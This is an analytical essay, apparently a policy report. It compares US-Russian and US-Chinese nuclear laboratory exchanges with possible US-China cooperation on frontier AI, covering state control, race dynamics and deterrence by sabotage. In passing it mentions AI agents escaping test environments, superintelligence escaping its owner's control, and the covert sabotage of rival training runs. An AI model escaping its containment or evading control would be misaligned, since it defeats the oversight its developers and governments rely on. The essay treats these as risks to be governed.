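The new work included better protection for nuclear stores, reliable records, and instruments that measure nuclear material without opening its container. These instruments detect radiation, so they can reveal that a thief has replaced the plutonium in a sealed can with sand, which a guard who only counts cans would miss. The Americans could teach all this without either side explaining how its warheads worked.

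Hecker (2023) writes in *Epilogue* that none of the West's fears came true. There were no serious nuclear accidents, very little material went missing, and nobody stole or sold a weapon. Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped create the programme, so he is not a neutral judge. The absence of a disaster also doesn't show what prevented it. Russian officials did not want to lose their own plutonium, and the United States had agreed to buy 500 tonnes of Russia's weapons-grade uranium to turn into reactor fuel (*Improving U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, Issues in Science and Technology). The timing is better evidence that the laboratories helped. Officials had an agreement in 1993, but the work sped up only when scientists could talk to each other directly.

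Talmadge argues in *Striking a Balance* that this kind of cooperation works best when officials set the goals, find the money and coordinate, while scientists build trust, write the technical plans and oversee the work on the ground. She attributes the stagnation after the late 1990s mainly to too much bureaucracy. Most of the remaining joint work stopped after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

### How the exchange with China began

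The exchange with China owed a good deal to the friendship between the physicists Ray Nix and Yang Fujia, who belonged to the same research group in Copenhagen in 1964. Nix went to Los Alamos and Yang to Fudan University in Shanghai. Yang toured Los Alamos in 1978 and spent the next 16 years introducing the lab's leaders to China's weapons scientists.

Each side wanted to learn about the other's weapons. When Yang arranged a second American visit to Lop Nur in 1990, three of the five visitors had links to American intelligence. Hecker writes that the Chinese hosts knew that only the other two were full-fledged weapons scientists.

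China and the United States had different rules for approving contact between their nuclear scientists. The director of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, could approve visits by foreign scientists himself, but visits by foreign officials needed approval from higher up. Yang therefore advised Hecker to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". Hecker needed much more permission from the US government. Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, authorised the exchange in July 1994, and a group from six government bodies then supervised it.

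The Chinese academy wanted to work on subjects such as laser fusion, shock waves and computational physics, but the State Department limited the exchange to nonproliferation and the safekeeping of nuclear material. Joint projects began in 1997, and in June 1998 the two sides demonstrated a complete protection system at a civilian institute in Beijing.

Each country kept important things from the other. The Energy Department would not let Chinese scientists see the Nevada Test Site, although Americans had visited Lop Nur. In October 1994, the academy carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur while Hecker was visiting its main centre in Mianyang, and he did not know about it at the time.

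### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under the Republican Christopher Cox to investigate whether two American satellite companies had given China missile technology. The committee later investigated the weapons laboratories too. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an American submarine missile warhead.

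In May 1999 the committee reported that China had stolen classified information on the W88 and six other warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats had adopted the report unanimously, the Congressional Research Service notes elsewhere, but some members later criticised it. American agencies and Congress now strongly discouraged contact with Chinese weapons scientists, and the Chinese government cut off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

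A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reported to the Director of Central Intelligence in April 1999 that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its programme. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China "has never stolen any nuclear secrets from any country", according to the Arms Control Association, an American nonprofit, but the panel's findings make that hard to believe. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. It also saw potential value in the laboratory contacts and asked for a separate assessment of them.

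Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, go further than the panel, finding errors of fact in the Cox report and judging several of its conclusions unwarranted. One of them, Marco Di Capua of the Livermore weapons laboratory, also defends the exchange itself. In *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), he rejects the report's suggestion that contacts between the scientists were uncontrolled, and writes that elaborate controls were in place from the start. He had an interest in saying so, but Hecker separately complained that the controls were stifling.

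The dates also make the formal exchange an unlikely source of the stolen designs. The informant came forward in 1995, the year the exchange's steering groups first met, and joint projects started two years later. The informal visits had gone on since 1978, so the dates don't rule them out, but none of the accounts cited here shows that the secrets leaked through them.

The best-known suspect was Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, though they persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker has little sympathy for Lee and calls his security violations egregious, but writes that nobody has proved the allegations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

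### Why the laboratories never fully resumed

By 2004 relations between Washington and Beijing were good again, and both laboratories wanted to restart their cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research, asked for a letter saying the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, the American official responsible for the laboratories, could get agreement on "legal" but not "beneficial", because too many people in the Bush administration believed the Cox Report.

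Qian had a personal reason to insist, because many Chinese people had also believed the report and concluded that the celebrated founders of their weapons programme had succeeded through theft. According to Hecker, even friends and family seemed to think so.

Some work continued through civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped improve security at 11 Chinese facilities that held radioactive material. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) described a proposal from the physicist Hui Zhang to restart the laboratory exchanges with less sensitive subjects. In 2026 Hecker wrote that the exchanges had still not recovered.

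Hecker mainly argues that cooperation helped make China a responsible nuclear state, and that Americans overrate theft as an explanation for its weapons. He has good evidence that China's civilian institutes improved, because he saw this over some 40 visits. His evidence on the military side is much weaker. He admits that the Americans lost contact there and do not know how many of the improvements China adopted. He also accepts that no outsider can tell how much the stolen designs helped.

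### Did the Pugwash conferences matter?

Scientists from both sides of the Cold War also met unofficially at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. The evidence is fairly weak for admirers' claim that the conferences prepared the way for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Much of it consists of participants' memories and the fact that ideas discussed at the meetings later appeared in treaties, but governments were working on the same ideas and had their own reasons to sign.

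There is better evidence that unofficial meetings helped people stay in touch. Du Xiangwan, a senior Chinese weapons scientist who met Hecker in 1994, already knew several leading American physicists through Pugwash. After 1999, China's weapons academy refused to deal with the American laboratories but kept meeting American academics, and one of them, John Lewis of Stanford, helped Hecker get back in touch in 2004. But Lewis could not produce the letter General Qian wanted. Members of today's unofficial dialogues on AI can likewise keep talking but cannot give official permission.

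### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the technology | Government laboratories | Mostly private companies |
| Who uses it | Armed forces, with civilian nuclear power partly separate | Companies, scientists, soldiers and the public, often using the same model |
| What a thief takes | Material, which then goes missing, or designs | A copy of the weights, while the original stays in place |
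| How to compare countries | Tests, warheads and tonnes of material | Benchmarks and estimates of computing power |

In 1946 the US government controlled all the relevant knowledge, so Britain had nobody else to turn to. When Anthropic withheld a model from Britain's AI Security Institute in September 2026, the institute could still test OpenAI's. A foreign institute has more potential partners when several companies hold the technology. But an official letter can achieve less with a company than Einhorn's did with the weapons laboratories in 1994. Those laboratories belonged to the government that authorised the exchange and were eager to begin, whereas an AI company has to consider its customers, shareholders and trade secrets.

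Nuclear cooperation also benefited from a workable division between civilian and military institutes. Even after the Cox Report, American and Chinese regulators kept discussing power station safety. It is much harder to limit cooperation to civilian AI, because the same model can serve both defenders and attackers.

The methods that worked in Russia depend on material being hard to copy. A careful inventory will show that a kilogram of plutonium is missing, but it will not show that someone has copied a model's weights, because the originals are still there. AI developers therefore have to monitor who opens the files and how much data leaves their facilities. The W88 case is a closer match to the theft of weights, because China got information rather than material. The United States still had its designs and could not tell how much China had gained from them.

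Nuclear powers were fairly easy to compare by their number of tests. When Hecker planned a new exchange in 2004, he could cite counts of 45 for China, 715 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. China clearly had more to learn, and he could choose subjects accordingly. (China's count was probably off by one, since Zhang argues in a 2025 book that it set off two bombs at once in June 1996.) AI has no agreed measure like this; benchmark rankings and training computation are only rough guides. Officials may therefore find it harder to judge whether an exchange would end their lead, and they will often refuse when they can't tell.

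### Which lessons still apply?

A ban written into law is harder to undo than an official's request. Macmillan could not get around an Act of Congress by negotiating, and it took Britain twelve years to get weapon designs again. The White House reportedly dropped its 2026 request about British testers within weeks. If Congress wrote such a restriction into law, a British minister would be far less likely to get it removed so quickly.

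Developers can sometimes share the purpose of a safeguard without sharing its design. An American developer could tell Chinese engineers that its safeguard cuts an agent's network connection when the agent leaves its test environment, and explain why, without showing them the code. This works less well for AI safeguards that depend heavily on details. A coded lock on a nuclear weapon is easy to understand from a short description, but a description of how to train a model to obey its limits may be useless without the training data and months of experience.

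Talmadge's division of labour probably also applies to AI, because it depends on how officials and scientists work rather than on nuclear technology. Treasury officials can decide that the United States and China should compare their tests of AI agents, but they would waste a lot of time if every technical question about those tests had to go through them.

An AI exchange would also need protection against a spying scandal. American developers already accuse Chinese ones of copying their models, so a joint testing programme would obviously come under suspicion after any theft, as the laboratories did in 1999. The nuclear exchange had real controls, but they did little to protect it once the accusations became public. Two AI institutes could record every question and file they exchanged and let each government's investigators read the record. They could also publish a short joint statement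 each year on what each side had gained. General Qian spent years asking for a statement like that, and it would have been much easier to get in June 1998, when the two sides were demonstrating their new equipment in Beijing.

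## Does state control make international agreement easier or harder?

State control probably makes it easier for countries to agree on limits that every developer must obey, and harder for their scientists to work together. A government can order all its developers to stop at a danger threshold, which no company can do. But state control also involves security agencies, any of which may be able to block a joint test. Some writers also ask whether a government should build the most advanced AI itself, and their answers depend largely on how they expect China to react.

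Most of them concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people, and superintelligence, which here means AI far beyond human ability.

### Why a government might be the better partner

A government can bind all its developers at once, though American officials couldn't promise much while federal reviews stay voluntary. Congress could make the reviews mandatory if a treaty required it. Holding the government itself to a treaty is harder, because no higher authority can enforce one. If it breaks the treaty, other states can only retaliate, so the treaty lasts only while each side prefers it to a race.

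Governments may also be better at protecting models from theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report's finding that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from a determined state without government help. An agreement about who may hold a model achieves little if a third country can steal the model. But a government can help guard a company's data centre without taking over the company.

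Fewer parties have to agree when governments negotiate. This helps most with a limit on training, which fails if one leading developer stays out. It helps much less with a joint test, which needs only two willing developers and is more likely to happen when there are more developers to ask.

Only a government can let foreign inspectors into a military data centre or force an unwilling company to admit them. Governments often refuse because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is keeping an agreement may also see enough to threaten its security. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) takes this explanation from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. State control increases the security risk of inspections if it puts military and commercial work in the same buildings.

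Katzke and Futerman think states could avoid most of the problem by training superintelligence in different data centres from the ones that run AI for the armed forces. They accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable and both will be everywhere. But they argue that a superintelligence project would stand out. This is doubtful as long as developers sell the products of their largest training runs to the public, because an inspector could not easily tell which run was forbidden. A separate government facility would be easier to identify, but inspectors would find it harder to get in.

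Governments can also remove the competition-law risk that American developers would face if they agreed to slow down together, though each government can do so only under its own laws. If every government imposed the same limit, the companies wouldn't need an agreement among themselves.

### Why a government might be the worse partner

Governments are secretive about anything they consider a matter of national security. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026) expect a race between states to increase secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. Companies keep secrets too, as Anthropic did when it refused to give a British committee the full METR report. But classified information is harder to share, because an engineer may go to prison for revealing it, whereas an executive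 can quickly decide to release a trade secret.

Rendall and colleagues also argue that no state benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to publish its methods for controlling one and could do so without waiting for an agreement. Governments will still hesitate to publish methods that would also help a rival's army.

Agencies that had no part in a company's decisions may gain a veto over them. Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the June decision on Anthropic's Fable 5. He adds that it is still unclear who has the authority to restrict a model. A foreign institute that wanted access would not have known whom to ask. A president or a senior enough Chinese leader can overrule their country's agencies. Triolo mentions a rumour that Cai Qi, one of Xi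 Jinping's closest colleagues, might join the dialogue with the United States, which would give the Chinese side authority from the top. But leaders have little time, and few will spend it on a testing protocol.

Policy also changes with politics. The June export order lasted 18 days, and the White House reportedly dropped its request about British testers within weeks. If each of two governments had a 10% chance of abandoning an agreement in any year, the chance that both would still be in it after four years would be 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

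The June review process and the September accord depend on a president's decisions, and the next president could drop both. Companies also change their policies, often faster than governments do, and some agreements between states last for decades, as the British-American nuclear agreement has.

### How each side misreads the other

Triolo thinks the biggest danger is that each government will mistake the other's partial control over its developers for preparation for war. Chinese analysts have noticed that Anthropic has had a dispute with the Pentagon and has placed engineers inside the NSA. They conclude that Washington will not let a company's values override national security once AI becomes strategically important. They can also point to a former NSA director on OpenAI's board and to American executives who compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons. American analysts often regard China's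 developers as effectively nationalized.

Suppose the United States moves its best model into a guarded facility solely to stop thieves from copying the weights. The Chinese government can see the guards but not the reason for them, and a weapons project would look much the same. So it tightens travel restrictions on its researchers and takes closer control of computing power. US officials treat this as proof that China is building a weapon, and classify more of their own work. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, because both governments have acted defensively and each now feels less safe.

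Some of this apparent misreading is correct. Triolo cites reports from early June 2026 that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably for later attacks. If the reports are true, Chinese analysts have good reason to connect Anthropic with American intelligence, and diplomats will not reassure them by explaining that it is a private company. Triolo accepts that both sides' readings may be accurate but objects that they are incomplete, because the same models are also commercial products and scientific tools.

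Public evidence on whether China is racing towards superintelligence is thin. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were, at least in public. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the claim that China is racing comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which would be odd in an all-out race. This evidence would not reveal a secret Chinese programme. Even if China is not racing now, it may feel that it has to if American officials act as though there is a race.

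Comparisons with nuclear weapons make this more likely. Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejects them because his company's chips also run video games and medical imaging, and says that he "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". Huang has an obvious commercial interest in this argument. Triolo nevertheless thinks Huang has identified a real problem, because executives who describe their products as close to weapons give both governments a reason to treat those products that way.

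### Twenty-five pairs or two governments?

Suppose the United States and China each have five leading developers. If every American developer had to make a separate agreement with every Chinese one, they would need 25 agreements, whereas the two governments would need only one.

But if five American agencies must each approve the agreement, and each independently has a 0.8 probability of doing so, the chance that all five approve is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If five Chinese bodies must also approve, each with the same independent probability, the chance falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

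Ten developers could have the same 11% chance of reaching an agreement if all ten had to accept one common limit and each independently had a 0.8 probability of accepting it. The chance of agreement depends more on how many people can block it than on how many parties sign it.

The table shows the chance that everyone approves.

| Bodies that must approve | Each approves with probability 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
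|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 13% | 51% | 73% | 86% |
| 5 | 3% | 33% | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% |

State control looks worse if the aim is a single joint test. Suppose each of the 25 pairs of developers has a 10% chance of arranging one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one pair succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. If five American agencies must first approve such tests in general, and each does so with the same probability of 0.8, the chance of at least one test falls to about 30%.

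All these probabilities are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the agencies decide independently. If the five agencies always followed the president, they would approve or refuse together, and the chance of approval would be 80%. If no two agencies ever refused the same proposal, the chance would be zero, because each agency refuses a fifth of the time and so each proposal would get exactly one refusal.

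The sketch also gives negotiators only one attempt. In practice, they would ask an agency why it had refused, change the text and try again. If each agency that refused got one more chance, again with a probability of 0.8, it would approve at some point with a probability of 0.96. The chance that all five approved would rise from 33% to 82%. (This assumes that changes made for one agency don't lose the support of another, which they often would.)

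The sketch also leaves out the value of each agreement. A government's promise can cover every developer in the country, rather than just the two companies that sign a private agreement. Sensible refusals also count as failures in the arithmetic, such as when an agency stops a joint test because the questions would teach people to make a virus more contagious.

### Negotiating abroad and at home

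The political scientist Robert Putnam described a similar problem in his 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*. A government's negotiator bargains both with foreigners and with the people at home who must accept the result. The agreements those people would accept make up what Putnam calls the country's "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

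For instance, suppose the United States and China are negotiating how quickly each must warn the other when an AI agent escapes from a test. China will accept any deadline up to 24 hours. The American cybersecurity agency CISA needs at least 6 hours to confirm what happened, and the NSA needs at least 12 to remove secrets from the message. The two governments can therefore agree on any deadline between 12 and 24 hours. If another American agency gains a veto and insists on 36 hours, they can't agree on any deadline, even if both presidents want one.

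A small win-set can also help a negotiator. If China asks for a warning within 8 hours, the American negotiator can truthfully answer that the NSA would never accept it, and so get a longer deadline. But too many such constraints leave no deal that both sides would accept. A foreign government can also enlarge the other side's win-set. The NSA might accept a shorter deadline if China offered technical details of attacks that American agencies wanted to understand.

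State control changes an AI developer's role in international negotiations. When Anthropic could arrange a test with foreign scientists on its own, it negotiated with them directly. Once it needs an official's consent, it becomes one of the domestic groups that its government has to satisfy. It can't sign an agreement itself, but it can still lobby against one or make it fail by withholding its engineers' help.

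Putnam also distinguishes a government that chooses to break its word from one that can't get its own side to comply, which he calls involuntary defection. This could happen to Bessent if he promised Chinese officials that American developers would run certain tests, but they refused. A law requiring the tests would reduce this risk. A formal treaty would be harder to arrange, because the Senate must approve it by a two-thirds majority.

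International negotiations can also help one side of a domestic argument. Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise. In each country, some officials already wanted the policy but could not get it adopted without the international deal. American officials who want to make incident reports mandatory might likewise find it easier to do so if China offered to require them too.

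### Would a single state project help?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the American government would have to take charge of superintelligence. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness, he wrote that "random CEOs" could not be left with something as dangerous as a nuclear button. He thought only a government could provide a proper chain of command, manage the safety problems and lead a coalition of democracies to victory over authoritarian states. He presented this mainly as a prediction, and expected a government project to be under way within a few years.

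In his plan, agreement with rivals comes after the race. The United States would get far enough ahead to use part of its lead for safety work, then use its strength to set and enforce rules for everyone else. China could cooperate by accepting those rules. Joint research between equals has little place in this plan, at least until the United States has won.

Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan would work only if China let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The US government would then have to intimidate or disarm the Chinese government without unacceptable losses, and care enough about safety to use its advantage to promote it. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration, despite its stated aim of "global AI dominance". An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator in the United States, even though the plan is meant to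 prevent dictatorship.

Aschenbrenner's supporters can answer that a divided private industry would face the same Chinese reaction with less discipline and weaker security. This is a serious argument, but it assumes that centralization would leave China's behaviour roughly unchanged, which Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) questions. Pooling all Western computing power would speed up the American project, and a bigger lead might let it slow down later for safety. But China might centralize too, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try harder to steal the model weights, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the chip supply. American politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it hard to pause at the critical moment, however large their lead.

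Forethought, a research organisation, is uncertain, but its best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. With several projects, rival experts can expose each other's mistakes, and developers have a reason to publish safety work to look more responsible than their competitors. A single project would also be closer to the government, since there is "only one President", who can keep in close touch with one project more easily than with five.

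The note says little about joint work with foreign scientists, but the implications are fairly clear. Foreign scientists would have less published safety work to read and only one organisation to approach, with no competitor to try if it refused. But the project's leaders could speak for all of Western AGI development, which no company can.

Forethought argues that governments can get many of the benefits without merging developers. They could protect several developers from spies, or require a central body's approval before anyone trains a much more capable model. A foreign government could then negotiate limits with the central body while its own scientists kept working with the developers.

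### A coalition with an American majority

In January 2026, as part of *The International AGI Project Series*, Forethought also published a plan for several governments to develop AGI together. *An international project to develop AGI* models the project on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later.

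The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, bringing the founders' total to 67%, just above the two-thirds threshold. So if every share carried a vote and no later member supported the United States, a single founder could block a major decision. Each founder would also have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres.

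These arrangements would give allies much firmer rights than Britain's testers have under their voluntary agreements. They would be less attractive to China, which might well see them as a politer version of Aschenbrenner's coalition. China could buy shares, but members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, and the United States could decide most things without them. A country that broke this rule or attacked a member would lose all AI-related trade.

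The plan tries to address this by offering countries that follow the rules a share of the profits, access to some of the models, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. China might not believe that promise. The plan's author is not fully convinced either, worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power, and has become more hesitant since first writing it.

### Is the race a trap that both sides could avoid?

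Katzke and Futerman start from Aschenbrenner's assumption that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They argue that if this is true, a race is extremely dangerous. A rival that expected permanent defeat might attack before the project was finished. AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Even if the owner kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could overpower their own country's democracy.

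A country may still race if it fears that its rival will. In one example, American leaders see a 10% chance that building superintelligence will end in disaster. They also see a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back, which they consider as bad as the disaster. They will therefore build it, even though both countries would be safer if neither did.

Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. The table uses their numbers to show how well one country does in each case. (Their own table, read in the usual order, swaps the 0 and the 2, which would contradict their explanation.)

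| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The country races | 2 | 1 |

If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + 1 × (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better when q is above 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, a country could trust its rival very little and still be wise to hold back, so inspections could be far from perfect.

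The result depends heavily on the 0, though. A country might put the outcome at −50 if it held back while its rival gained complete military dominance. It would then need to be about 86% sure that its rival would hold back too before doing so itself. If a race between the two was nearly as bad, at −40, the required confidence would fall to about 56%. Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree partly about how these two disasters compare, and no one has a good way to measure either.

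In the model, state control could make international agreement easier or harder. A government can open every data centre in the country to inspectors, which gives its rival a reason to raise q. But moving its best researchers into a classified building lowers q, even if they do only safety research there.

Katzke and Futerman see political will as a bigger obstacle than technology. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues are less confident about long-term enforcement, because better algorithms would probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Even two governments that trusted each other completely would then have to worry about others building it.

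### Cooperation under the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that states would keep to a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want many of the capabilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They also oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI. They argue that satellites would easily spot its desert compound, many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and China would respond before it succeeded.

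Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. If one country came close to building a superintelligence that could dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project. They might begin by spying, then secretly damage a training run, then attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and bomb it only if all else failed. Every country would know this, so none would try to build one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

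This still leaves room for cooperation. A country that fears sabotage has a reason to admit inspectors, who can confirm that a data centre is only running chatbots. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI systems might one day do this inspection, since they could read secret code and report only whether it broke the rules. They also want rivals to agree on which attacks are more serious, and perhaps to share off-switches. Governments would have to negotiate these arrangements, since no company could make or withdraw a threat to bomb a data centre.

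Scientists would find it harder to cooperate. The strategy encourages states to break into developers' messages and phones, and to corrupt their data, so an American security officer would be right to treat a visiting Chinese engineer as a possible saboteur. Training runs also go wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang count as an advantage because it hides the sabotage. But a developer could then mistake any serious bug for a foreign attack. The American and Chinese governments would need a way to warn and reassure each other even more than they do now, although they would have less reason to believe each other.

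Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat would be credible. They are unsure whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's project, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over research that looked harmless. They think leaders might take the risk if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. By then, the saboteurs might have only weeks to act, and the engineers who best understood what was happening would probably be working in a building closed to foreigners.
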